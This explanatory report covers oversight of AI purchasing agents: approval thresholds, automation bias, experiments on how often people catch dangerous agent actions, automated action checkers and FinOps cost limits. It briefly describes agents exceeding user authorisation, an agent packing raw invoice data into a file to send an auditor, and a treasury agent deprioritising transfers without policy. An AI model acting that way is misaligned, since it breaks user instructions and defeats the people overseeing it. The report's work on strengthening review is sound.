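Aident AI's product uses two separate approvals, one for the risk of a specific action and one for its price, and neither can replace the other. In an August 2026 check, its system rated reading a database record at risk level 1 and creating one at level 3, although both were free. The company suggests testing a workflow by trying a risky action with only the cost approved, then an expensive action with only the risk approved. The system should block both. Aident AI sells the product it describes and reports no error rates, but any firm can run these tests on its own system.

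The two decisions may also need different people. The head of the department can judge whether the report is worth $150, but the designer who owns the files can better judge whether the firm can lose them. The $1,200 order also needs both decisions, because the manager has to accept the price and someone has to decide whether this supplier may hold the firm's data. Reading data can also be harmful, so the firm would need to approve the disclosure if the agent sent the cloud records to an outside service to produce its report.

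### When a person should look

If a review takes six minutes and staff time costs $60 an hour, each review costs $6. The main options for the illustrative agent's 50 purchases a month compare roughly as follows. The costs are invented and assume that reviewing similar purchases together halves the time.

| Method | Reviews and monthly cost | Delay | What it can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each purchase | 50 reviews, $300 | Hours or days for every order | Any error the reviewer notices |
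| Weekly batch approval | 50 reviews, about $150 | Up to a week | The same errors, plus duplicates within the batch |
| Review after payment | 50 reviews, about $150 | None | Only losses the firm can still reverse |
| Escalation of selected purchases | 10 reviews, $60 | Only for the selected orders | Errors in the selected orders |

Approving every purchase would add 15% to the firm's $2,000 of monthly spending. Approving purchases in batches costs less and makes it easier to see that several employees have asked for the same thing, but an employee may have to wait a week for a $40 tool. Review after payment suits monthly plans, because the firm can cancel a bad one and lose only the first payment or two, but it doesn't suit the $1,200 contract. The review also has to happen soon after the purchase. Kyriba describes a European treasury team whose agent had started ranking some internal transfers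 as low priority, although no policy called for this. An internal audit found the problem eight weeks after the agent started work.

Most recent advice is to automate routine work and escalate the rest. *AI for ICFR*, from the accounting firm Crowe, suggests that people review high-risk work directly and review exceptions in structured, lower-risk work. PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval* lists payment size, unfamiliar activity and conflicting information among the reasons to involve a person. PYMNTS's *Tungsten Automation Says Scale Will Keep Humans in the Payment Loop* adds unusual locations. The executives work for companies that sell payment technology and are giving opinions about good practice.

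For purchasing, cost and irreversibility are the easiest triggers to enforce. Software can read the amount from the order, and it can treat any contract as irreversible unless the seller is on a list of sellers that allow cancellation. Low confidence is harder to use, because a language model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. In an example from COSO, an agent that matches accounting records may post an entry by itself only if its confidence is above a validated threshold and the entry breaks no policy, and all other entries go to a person.

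Organisations can validate a confidence score by comparing past scores with results. If the illustrative agent gave 200 past orders a confidence of 95%, about 10 of them should have been wrong if the score is accurate. Even an accurate score can fail against a dishonest seller, who succeeds by making the agent confident. Low confidence is a good reason to add a review, but high confidence isn't a reason to skip one that the amount or the contract terms require.

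### Deriving the threshold

A firm can estimate the amount above which a review pays for itself. Let A be the amount of the purchase, p the chance that the purchase is a mistake, s the share of the money lost if it is, and d the chance that the reviewer catches the mistake. On average, a review then saves A × p × s × d. If the review costs c, it is worth doing when

A × p × s × d > c

Dividing both sides by p × s × d gives the threshold:

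A > c ÷ (p × s × d)

Suppose a review costs $6, a mistaken purchase loses 80% of its price and the reviewer catches 70% of mistakes. With an error rate of 2%, the threshold is

6 ÷ (0.02 × 0.8 × 0.7) = 6 ÷ 0.0112 ≈ **$536**

With an error rate of 0.6%, the upper bound after 500 clean purchases, it is

6 ÷ (0.006 × 0.8 × 0.7) = 6 ÷ 0.00336 ≈ **$1,786**

Each review costs $6. At the 2% rate, reviewing an average $40 purchase saves about 45 cents, so reviewing all 50 purchases in a month would cost $300 and save about $22. Reviewing a $5,000 purchase would save $56 on average.

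The $1,200 order falls between the two thresholds, so whether it needs a review depends on which error rate the firm uses. The 0.6% rate would be wrong here because it comes from small monthly plans. If the firm has little evidence about annual contracts, it should assume a high rate. For example, one error in 50 comparable purchases gives an upper bound of about 9% on the error rate, which puts the threshold at $119.

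The firm can also set different thresholds for different kinds of purchase. Suppose the overall error rate is 2%, but orders from new sellers and orders with changed prices make up a fifth of purchases and contain four-fifths of the errors. Their error rate is 8%, and the rate for other orders is 0.5%. A review is worth its cost for orders above $134 in the riskier group and above $2,143 in the rest. Compared with a single threshold of $536, these thresholds let the reviewer spend more time on the orders that are more likely to contain errors.

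The formula raises the threshold when reviewers catch fewer mistakes. If they catch 35% instead of 70%, the threshold at the 2% rate doubles from $536 to $1,071. It rises because a poor review is worth less, but the purchases are no safer, so the firm should improve the review or reduce what the agent may buy. This matters in practice because reviewers tend to pay less attention when almost everything they see is correct.

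The firm may be unable to afford a mistake even on a purchase too small to justify a $6 review. At the 0.6% rate, a purchase just under $1,786 loses $8.57 on average, and a single mistake loses about $1,430. The earlier calculation capped the average loss at $3, which gave a limit of $500 after the same 500 clean purchases. If the two methods give different limits, the firm should use the lower one.

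### What the formula omits

Delay is the easiest omission to correct. If waiting for approval costs the firm another $20 in lost working time, each review costs $26 in total, and the threshold at the 2% rate rises to $2,321. Instead of raising the threshold, a firm could speed up its approvals, which would reduce the lost time without letting more purchases through without review.

Splitting is harder to deal with. Four orders of $500 each stay below a $536 threshold, so the firm still needs running totals for each request and each seller. A dishonest seller who knows the threshold can still charge $530, so the error rate just below the threshold may rise once it is set. In response, the firm can review a random tenth of the smaller purchases. For the illustrative agent, this means five reviews a month, at a total cost of $30. These reviews also keep the estimate of the error rate up to date.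 Without them, the estimate would rest on purchases that nobody had checked.

Some approvals are compulsory regardless of how much they save. If the firm's delegation of authority requires a manager's signature above $1,000, that limit applies even if the calculated threshold is $1,786. In *Does Your AI Need a Boss?*, Chandrasekhar, Gesser and other lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton argue that a company keeps its legal and regulatory duties when it delegates work to AI. They recommend approval gates and restricted access in addition to written instructions.

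The formula's most serious omission is harm that has little to do with the price, because it assumes that a mistake loses some share of the amount. For mistakes that delete files or expose customer data, the firm has to replace A × s with the whole possible loss. In the earlier example, where one purchase in 1,000 loses the firm $20,000, a review that prevents 70% of such losses saves $14 on average, for a net gain of $6 even when the purchase is free. Irreversible actions therefore need their own approval rule, with no minimum amount.

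### Guidance on AI in financial approvals

None of the recent guidance from internal-control bodies sets a standard amount to replace this calculation. COSO's guidance on generative AI, released on 23 February 2026 (Deloitte, *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*, 2026), applies its general framework from 2013 to systems such as language models and agents. KPMG (2026) distinguishes the framework, which sets authoritative expectations, from such guidance, which helps companies apply them.

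COSO advises treating an AI system's output as a claim that needs evidence, with more human checking where the risk is greater. For example, if an AI system matches records to supporting documents as part of a financial control, COSO considers the company to be relying on AI when a manager approves the result using only the AI output, but not when the manager repeats the match for all the records or a sample. When a company relies on AI, COSO expects it to document the prompt, settings and model version, explain how it chose samples, and keep evidence that the control worked.

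A purchasing manager who approves the $1,200 order after reading only the agent's comparison of three suppliers adds little independent evidence. The manager could test the agent's claims in a few minutes by opening the supplier's quote and checking the price and cancellation terms.

Financial Executives International (FEI), an association of senior finance staff, has published its own framework for AI in financial reporting. FEI's *AI Is In Your Financial Processes. Are Your Internal Controls Ready?* explains that the framework focuses on testing results because companies often can't inspect how a model reached them. Its four methods are human review, performance tests, comparison of several models and continuous analysis of the data. COSO lists the same four and adds validation by an outside party. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2026), which represents American audit firms, recommends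 the FEI framework to companies.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, has held back from detailed rules on AI in financial reporting. *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting* (Ho, 2026) reports that Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, considered the technology too varied and fast-moving for such rules. In June 2026, he said he expected his office to issue reminders and questions for companies to consider. He also raised concerns about AI in the services companies buy. Speakers at a December 2025 conference had already reminded auditors to maintain human oversight of AI-driven controls (CAQ, 2025).

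COSO's most specific advice for purchasing is about changing the threshold. In its example of an agent that posts accounting entries, several people must approve any change to the confidence threshold, and staff then check a sample of the entries posted after the change. COSO lists "threshold creep" as a risk, where the threshold shifts until the system handles too much on its own. A spending threshold could creep in the same way. A manager with a long queue might raise it from $500 to $600, and then to $800 the next quarter, without any new evidence about the agent's errors. This would be harder if the manager and a member of the finance staff both had to approve each increase and record the error rate that justifies it.

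## How well human approvers catch mistakes

The threshold calculation assumed that a reviewer catches 70% of mistaken purchases. That number was invented, and recent experiments suggest it may be far too high. In one experiment with 1,053 participants, people caught fewer than 14% of the dangerous actions that an AI agent appeared to propose.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to over-trust an automated system, especially one that has been reliable. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review of earlier studies, Parasuraman and Manzey give the standard explanation, which is that people check a system less when other work competes for their attention. They found the bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice or training doesn't remove it.

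*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, distinguishes two ways a reviewer can fail. The reviewer may follow wrong advice, as when the purchasing manager approves the wrong plan on the example agent's recommendation. The reviewer may also miss something because the system gave no warning, as when the agent doesn't mention that a contract renews automatically. The second failure is probably harder to prevent, since nothing on the screen prompts the manager to look.

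A reliable agent makes both failures more likely. Suppose the manager reviews all 50 purchases a month. If the agent gets 10% wrong, there are five errors to find each month. If it gets 0.6% wrong, there is one error about every three months, after the manager has spent roughly 17 hours reading correct orders. A manager who starts skimming will usually notice no difference. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, one experiment found that people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though fewer than people doing the task by hand. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes a related problem in aviation, where pilots must watch for rare failures but people can't sustain that kind of attention for hours.

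### Experiments on people checking agents

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported the experiment with 1,053 people in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Its coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. A research vendor paid professional testers to use the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. In total, 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

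Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most permission prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a purchasing manager who answers for the firm's money may catch more mistakes. The decline over a session is only suggestive, because each tester saw just one dangerous command. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so the group that saw the command late may have included a larger share of careless testers.

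*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how the approval screen affects decisions. Each of 80 volunteers used one of four screens to judge 12 requests in email, document and procurement tasks. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent fills a file called report.csv with raw invoice rows, then asks to send it to the auditor, a request that looks harmless on its own.

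| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

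Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. Arranging the same facts better seemed to help further, but with 20 people per screen the difference could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the bad requests. Bad requests were far more common than they would be in a firm, and people who rarely see them would probably miss more.

A clearer screen can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. The final design helped people find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to accuracy, and people who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed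 a reasonable process. In one shopping task, a participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart held only two.

Oversight still has some value. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight web tasks alone and watched a video of an agent doing eight others. Letting the video play counted as approval. The sites used dark patterns, designs that manipulate users into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Hossain and colleagues report that overseeing an agent helped people avoid the manipulation but narrowed their attention and added mental effort.

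### What an approval rate shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code, and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic gave a rate of 97% and argued that a rate this high suggests many users click through by reflex.

The rate alone can't show this. If reviewers never refuse a good request, then

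Approval rate = 1 − (error rate × share of errors caught)

An approval rate alone doesn't show how well a reviewer catches mistakes. Suppose 2% of an agent's purchase requests are wrong and the reviewer catches 70% of those. The reviewer then refuses 1.4% of all requests and approves 98.6%. The approval rate is also 98.6% if 7% of requests are wrong and the reviewer catches 20% of those. But out of 1,000 requests, 6 errors get through in the first case and 56 in the second. The rate is even harder to interpret if the reviewer also refuses good requests by mistake.

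Anthropic's better argument is that its users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents and only 3% of permission prompts, so they evidently do push back when they are paying attention. But people have more to disagree with in a plan, including matters of taste, so part of the gap may have nothing to do with how carefully they review. The planted commands are much stronger evidence, because the researchers knew that users should have refused every one.

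### When experienced users stop approving each step

People also change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

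The agent may have earned this trust. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Experienced users may also have switched from approving every step to watching for signs of trouble, which is the explanation Anthropic favours for the rise in interruptions.

Neither has been proved, because the data contain no count of the errors that users missed. The Decoder was more sceptical about the same figures, reporting that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Users also interrupt for reasons other than correcting the agent. In about a third of interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, and in 17% they stepped in because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks,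 which need more human input.

All of these figures concern coding, where a programmer can test the code before releasing it and can stop the agent halfway through. A $40 payment takes seconds, which leaves almost no time to interrupt it, and there is no equivalent test for whether a contract's terms are acceptable. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in finance may take significant effort, which could slow the growth of trust. The rise in auto-approval among programmers therefore doesn't justify letting the illustrative firm's agent buy more without review.

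### How missed errors lead to promotion

Progressive trust depends on human corrections, so an error that nobody catches counts as a success. Suppose the agent makes five bad purchases out of 50 every month. The manager catches four of them in the first month, then three, two and one as the work becomes routine, so the correction rate falls from 8% to 2%. Under the Digital Apprentice rule, with the firm's maximum of 4%, the agent now qualifies for promotion, although its error rate is still 10%.

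Collecting more data doesn't make up for errors that reviewers miss. If reviewers catch every error, an agent with a true error rate of 8% has a 23% chance of meeting the 4% maximum in any one month, and combining four months of purchases cuts that chance to about 2%. If reviewers catch only one error in five, the chance is 95% in any one month and rises above 99% when four months are combined.

Weak review also distorts the approval threshold. At an error rate of 0.6%, the threshold was $1,786 when reviewers caught 70% of mistakes. If they catch 20%, it becomes

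6 ÷ (0.006 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 6 ÷ 0.00096 = **$6,250**

The firm would then let the agent sign a $5,000 contract unreviewed because its reviewers had become worse at their job. The mistake is to keep using 0.6%, which assumed that reviewers had caught every error in the 500 purchases. At a catch rate of 20%, the upper bound on the error rate is 3%, and the threshold is

6 ÷ (0.03 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 6 ÷ 0.0048 = **$1,250**

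If approvers catch 70% of errors, the same correction gives an error rate of 0.86% and the same threshold of $1,250. The catch rate cancels out because lowering it reduces the share of future errors that review catches and raises the estimated error rate by the same factor.

The risk is still much higher with weak review. An unreviewed $1,250 purchase could lose $30 on average if reviewers had caught 20% of past errors, but less than $9 if they had caught 70%. The firm's other rule does account for this, because it caps the average loss at $3. Under that rule, the 500 purchases support a limit of $500 if reviewers caught every error, $350 if they caught 70% and only $100 if they caught 20%. The lower of the two rules' limits applies, so at a 20% catch rate the agent stays at the $100 it started with.

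### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The firm needs to know its reviewers' catch rate to make these corrections. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that itself needs testing. The firm could model its own test on Anthropic's experiment.

Suppose someone in finance adds five bad orders a month to the 50 real ones that the purchasing manager reviews. One has too many seats, for example, and another presents an annual contract as a monthly plan. The payment software has a list of the planted orders, so it never pays them, even if the manager approves them. After six months, the manager has caught 6 of the 30, or 20%. With so few tests, the true catch rate could be from about 8% to 39%, but 70% is very unlikely.

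During the same six months, the manager found three errors in 300 real purchases, a correction rate of 1%. If the manager catches one error in five, there were probably about 15 errors, which is 5% of purchases and above the firm's maximum for promotion. Uncertainty in the catch rate alone means the number could be anywhere from 8 to 39. At $6 a review, the 30 tests cost $180, plus the time to invent them.

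If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the estimate will overstate how careful the manager is. The errors most worth copying are those nobody has noticed yet, which the firm can't copy. Planting errors also changes the manager's behaviour, because when one order in eleven is a test, the manager has a reason to read every order closely. This is useful, but the benefit may disappear when the tests stop, so the firm should keep planting a few. It also has to exclude the tests from the agent's own record.

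*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases known to be wrong and, where managers measure staff on how much they process, making sure that overriding the system doesn't harm their careers. If the firm judges the purchasing manager by how quickly the queue clears, planted errors will reveal careless review but won't give the manager time to review more carefully.

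### Other ways to improve review

Sending approvers fewer, more important requests should help most with fatigue. The example firm could ask the manager to review ten selected orders a month instead of 50, and show them the original request, the exact order and its consequences on one screen. It would still need to check a random sample of the smaller purchases after payment.

For these later checks, someone other than the original approver should choose a product from the employee's request before seeing what the agent bought. Otherwise the second reviewer may accept the agent's reasoning just as the first one did. At five purchases a month, it takes a year to check 60. Even if the reviewer misses nothing, finding no errors in those 60 rules out only error rates above about 5%.

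Rotating reviewers may limit boredom, and a newcomer may question something that a colleague has stopped noticing. But the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so fresh reviewers may not review carefully either. A newcomer may also know less about the suppliers and not realise that five employees have already bought the same tool. Since competing work is part of the problem, setting aside a quiet half-hour for reviews may help as much as rotating reviewers.

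In Anthropic's test, a second model that checks each action in place of the user did far better than people, blocking 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed. Adding a human reviewer would have raised the catch rate to just under 90%, assuming that people would have made the same decisions with the model's help.

These commands were clearly dangerous, but harmful actions are often less obvious in practice. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of the checker on 52 real cases in which the agent had done more than the user authorised, it missed 17%. It usually detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. In purchasing, a checker might similarly treat "get the team whatever it needs" as permission for an annual contract. Anthropic warns that the checker is no replacement for careful human review when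 the stakes are high.

Anthropic's checker sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something. This design would suit purchasing well, where a firm could give its own checker only the employee's request, the purchasing policy and the order. The checker should run on a different model from the purchasing agent. The firm would also need to test it with planted errors, since Anthropic tested its own checker on coding, not purchasing.

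### Singapore's guidance on auditing oversight

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, advises organisations to audit their reviewers as well as their agents. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reached version 1.5 in May 2026, with a further update in June. It recommends requiring human approval at these checkpoints:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data
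- irreversible actions, among which it includes payments
- unusual behaviour, such as using a system outside the agent's normal work
- limits that users set themselves, such as purchases above a certain amount

If a firm treated every payment as irreversible, all 50 of the illustrative agent's monthly purchases would need approval, which would recreate the fatigue that IMDA warns about. IMDA acknowledges in its framework that it is impractical at scale for humans to continuously oversee everything agents do, and elsewhere gives the example of requiring approval only for payments above a set amount. The firm could reasonably make an exception for monthly plans that it can cancel.

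IMDA wants approval requests to be short and clear and to state the risk, rather than present long logs. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues only partly supports this, because people made fewer unsafe approvals with a long log than with a short description. A short request therefore has to include the facts that matter. IMDA also suggests showing a confidence score, which could strengthen automation bias if the score is high when the agent is wrong. Its suggestion that reviewers of high-risk actions write down their reasons before deciding seems more useful, because it is harder to write a reason by reflex than to approve a request by reflex.

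To audit human oversight, IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, how long they take, and whether any reviewer's decisions differ sharply from the others'. Version 1.5 added the first two measures. A low rejection rate or a fast response may indicate careless approval, but neither measures how many errors people miss. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the best screen also led to faster decisions than the full log. If one manager refuses 1% of orders and another refuses 6%, the second may be more careful or may receive worse orders. The firm can find out by giving both managers the same planted errors.

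## What FinOps teams decide

Approvals and planted errors help the illustrative firm control what its agent buys, but they don't limit what the agent costs to run or determine who sets the budgets and thresholds. FinOps teams increasingly have to help with both.

The earlier figure of 98% of respondents managing AI spending comes from the FinOps Foundation's *State of FinOps 2026* (2026), up from 63% a year before. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced the 98% as a share of all 1,192 respondents, but only 693 answered the question. The question also covered the next 12 months, so the 98% probably includes some teams that only plan to manage AI spending. Because the survey draws on the FinOps community, it is weak evidence about companies with nobody in this role.

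Teams that manage AI spending may still not have it under control. Respondents' main difficulties were seeing what AI costs, dividing the bill between departments and working out what the company gets for the money.

### Budgets that ran out

The best-known overrun is at Uber, which had encouraged staff to use AI coding tools and ranked software engineers by how much they used them. In April 2026, its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information that "the budget I thought I would need is blown away already". The Information reported only that Uber used up its full-year AI budget within a few months, and gave no amount. Later accounts disagree about which budget ran out and when. *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* (Angelo, 2026) refers to the budget for AI coding tools, while other reports say that the money ran out by March or that it was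 the whole IT budget.

Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per AI coding tool, a spokesperson confirmed in Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). This is a generous cap. Willison (2026) calculated that an engineer using two tools could spend $36,000 a year, about 11% of the median pay of Uber engineers in the United States.

By August, Uber's weekly agent requests had grown 9.4 times since February, while its total AI spending had been stable since April, according to Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026). The company sends small tasks to cheaper models, limits interactive sessions to 400,000 tokens and shows engineers the running cost as they work. *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Naga credited engineering and said Uber hadn't restricted access. But the $1,500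 cap was already in force, and the published figures don't separate its effect from that of the engineering. Spending may also still be far above the original budget, since it has been stable only since April, when Naga said the budget was gone.

A company's AI bill can rise even as tokens get cheaper. Rogelberg cites a brief by the consultancy Bain, which found that token costs halved in the year to December 2025 while consumption grew by 450%. At those rates, a company's bill would be 2.75 times what it was a year earlier.

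Tesla set a lower cap of $200 a week per employee. Its engineers had often used thousands of dollars' worth of tokens in a week, but from 6 July 2026 employees needed sign-off to exceed the cap, according to Kay in *Tesla Caps Employee AI Spend at $200 per Week After Adoption Push*. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) lists Meta and AT&T among the other companies limiting staff use of AI.

SemiAnalysis considers Meta and Uber unrepresentative because the median company spends far less, according to a summary of its research in IBTimes UK's *Meta Employees Burned $221M in AI Tokens in One Month*. But smaller overruns seem common. DoiT's *The AI Spending Data Your Board Is About to Ask You About* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 500 finance leaders at British and American companies with at least 1,000 employees, in which 79% said they had gone over budget on AI in the past year. DoiT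 commissioned the survey from a research agency and sells tools for controlling AI costs, so it benefits if readers find the number alarming.

DoiT found that 89% of companies that rated their own FinOps practice as very mature or leading edge had overruns, averaging 30.9%. Among companies that rated their practice as early stage, 69% had overruns, averaging 16.1%. DoiT attributes the difference to mature companies running larger AI programmes and noticing overruns that others miss. This is plausible, but the results would look the same if FinOps did little to prevent overruns.

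### Why neither finance nor engineering can set the budget alone

In August 2026, the FinOps Foundation published an account of an hour-long discussion among experienced practitioners who had met to compare ways of estimating AI costs. *Who sets the AI budget?* (Morley, 2026) reports that they were stuck instead on who is entitled to set the budget.

Companies usually build budgets from the bottom up by asking each team what it needs. Morley argues that this fails when leadership is planning for ten or a hundred times as much AI work, because engineers won't ask for that much money. The illustrative agent uses $75 of tokens a month for its 50 purchases. The engineer who maintains it might request $90 a month for next year. If leadership wants agents to handle twenty times as many purchases, the right number is closer to $1,500 a month, but the engineer would have no reason to expect that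 from their own work.

Finance can't simply set the number from above either. It sees the total on the invoice, but not how much of it paid for useful work. It also tends to work more slowly. According to the FinOps Foundation, FinOps gives teams cost information in real time, while IT finance reports by accounting period. Morley's practitioners could forecast AI spending at most about twelve months ahead, and several refused to sign contracts longer than a year.

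The discussion took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so the account contains no company figures to check. The participants were also cost managers, who have an interest in concluding that finance and engineering need someone between them. The argument is still convincing, because finance can impose a flat cap like Tesla's without understanding the waste, but the cap cuts useful work along with useless work.

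### Where $100 of AI spending goes

The practitioners listed how a hypothetical $100 of AI spending is wasted. The examples in the second column apply their list to the illustrative agent.

| Source of waste | How it could look in a purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| A more expensive model than the task needs | The most capable model checks whether the firm has a spare licence |
| Idle or unnoticed usage | A test copy of the agent keeps checking prices after the trial has ended |
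| Overlong prompts | Every call includes the whole purchasing policy |
| Retries | The agent reloads a broken checkout page all night |
| Overlong answers | The agent writes two pages about a $40 licence |
| Unnecessary tool calls | The agent opens ten pricing pages when three would do |

One practitioner found that a coding tool's automatic mode chose a top model for trivial jobs, such as switching to another version of the code. Nobody noticed until a later review.

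Morley doesn't say how much of the $100 each of these wastes. If they waste $30 in total, cutting the budget to $70 doesn't remove the waste. An agent that works as before still wastes 30% of the smaller budget, which leaves only $49 for useful work. Engineers have to fix the agent before finance lowers the budget.

Some apparent waste is deliberate. The practitioners treat a high ratio of input to output tokens as a sign of overlong prompts, but a purchasing agent has to read long contracts and write short orders. One interviewee at the FinOps Foundation's conference told SiliconANGLE (2026) that a cost that looks inefficient may be a security requirement. If finance removed a second check of the supplier's bank details to save tokens, the firm could lose much more than it saved.

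### Layered limits on running cost

A monthly budget can't stop an agent that wastes money overnight. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* therefore recommends separate limits for each cycle, task and day. A cycle seems to mean one pass through the agent's loop of reasoning and acting. As with purchase limits, software outside the agent has to enforce these limits, and it does so by checking them before each model call.

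The illustrative agent normally handles about three requests a day, which cost $1.50 each in tokens. The firm could set these limits:

| Limit | Amount | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per cycle | $0.30 | One huge step, such as reading a 500-page document | Many ordinary steps |
| Per task | $6 | One request that goes on too long | Many separate requests |
| Per day | $15 | A day of unusually heavy use | A smaller rise that continues for weeks |

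The per-cycle limit wouldn't stop the illustrative retry loop, because each of the 800 calls costs only 7.5 cents, although AWS says that such limits catch runaway loops. The per-task limit would stop it after 80 calls. If a fault made the agent open a new task for every retry, the daily limit would stop it after 200 calls. The daily limit still allows $450 in a 30-day month, five times the normal cost, so the firm also needs a monthly budget.

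AWS also recommends throttling, or slowing the agent down as it approaches a limit instead of switching it off. Once the example agent has spent $10 in a day, the software could let it start only one request an hour. Employees would wait longer for their licences but still get them. Throttling suits a busy day, but it would only prolong a retry loop, so AWS combines it with automatic cutoffs for individual sessions. If a cutoff interrupts a purchase, the unique order numbers described earlier prevent a second payment.

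Alerts can catch problems that stay within the limits. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* advises collecting two to four weeks of normal data first, because alerts based on less produce too many false alarms. It then suggests a warning when a cost is two standard deviations from normal and a critical alert at three. The standard deviation measures how much a figure usually varies. If the illustrative agent normally costs $4.50 a day, with a standard deviation of $1.50, the warning comes at $7.50 and the critical alert at $9.

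If daily costs followed a bell curve, one normal day in 44 would trigger a false warning. This is tolerable for one agent, but a firm with 20 agents would get a false warning about every two days. Real costs may trigger false warnings more often, because a few long tasks can make a normal day expensive.

AWS also suggests starting alert thresholds for faults specific to agents, such as a session that uses five times its average number of tokens or a tool that the agent calls at three times the usual rate. The firm has to check these against its spending cutoffs. Five times the illustrative agent's average is $7.50, so the alert would never go off if the software stops every task at $6. An alert at $4 would give someone time to look at the task before it reaches the cutoff.

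The alert should go to whoever can fix the fault. AWS sends problems caused by an agent's behaviour to the agent's developers, and problems with the underlying computing to the operations team. The founder of a company with about 700 employees told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* that one person spent around $10,000 in a week because of a caching mistake. Someone noticed the mistake and the person corrected the software. A daily limit could have stopped the spending much sooner, since even the company's heavy users rarely spend more than $1,000 a week.

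### The cost of a completed purchase

AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* recommends reporting cost per completed task alongside total spending. AWS's *AGENTCOST05-BP02 Implement distributed cost tracing for multi-agent workflows* also recommends tracking the cost of coordinating several agents that share work.

Suppose the example agent receives 60 requests in a month. It completes 50 purchases, gives up on nine requests after the usual number of calls, and gets stuck overnight on one other. One of the 50 purchases is wrong, and staff spend half an hour cancelling and replacing it. A person also reviews ten of the orders.

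| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 59 requests at $1.50 in tokens | $88.50 |
| One overnight retry loop | $60.00 |
| Ten reviews at $6 | $60.00 |
| Half an hour of staff time at $60 an hour | $30.00 |
| Total | $238.50 |

Dividing the total cost by the 49 correct purchases gives $4.87 each, more than three times the $1.50 token cost of one request. This excludes the licence prices, which the firm would pay whoever did the buying. If an employee needs 20 minutes to buy a licence, at a cost of $20, the agent is still much cheaper.

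The $6 limit per task would cut the cost of the retry loop by $54 and the cost per correct purchase to $3.77. The firm might then try a model at half the price, which would save another $44.25 in tokens. But if the cheaper model made three wrong purchases instead of one, the extra corrections would cost $60, and the cost per correct purchase would rise to $4.26, with only 47 correct purchases. A finance team looking only at the token bill would call the change a success, because that bill would fall from $94.50 to $50.25.

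### Token allowances that depend on results

Companies also have to decide how much AI their employees may use. One of Morley's practitioners gives larger token allowances to employees who have shown they use them productively. The practitioner argued that a principal engineer producing large gains shouldn't have the same cap as someone who uses millions of tokens setting up their computer on their first day.

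This is progressive trust applied to people. Spending authority usually comes with the job instead, and some companies treat token spending the same way. At one cybersecurity company, junior staff have a guideline of $800 a month and senior staff $1,600 to $4,000, according to SemiAnalysis. Data scientists get the most because they work with larger datasets.

An allowance based on results can reinforce itself. If two equally good engineers start with different allowances, the one with more tokens may produce more and then earn a further increase. To limit this, a firm could give newcomers a full allowance for their first three months, before it measures their results.

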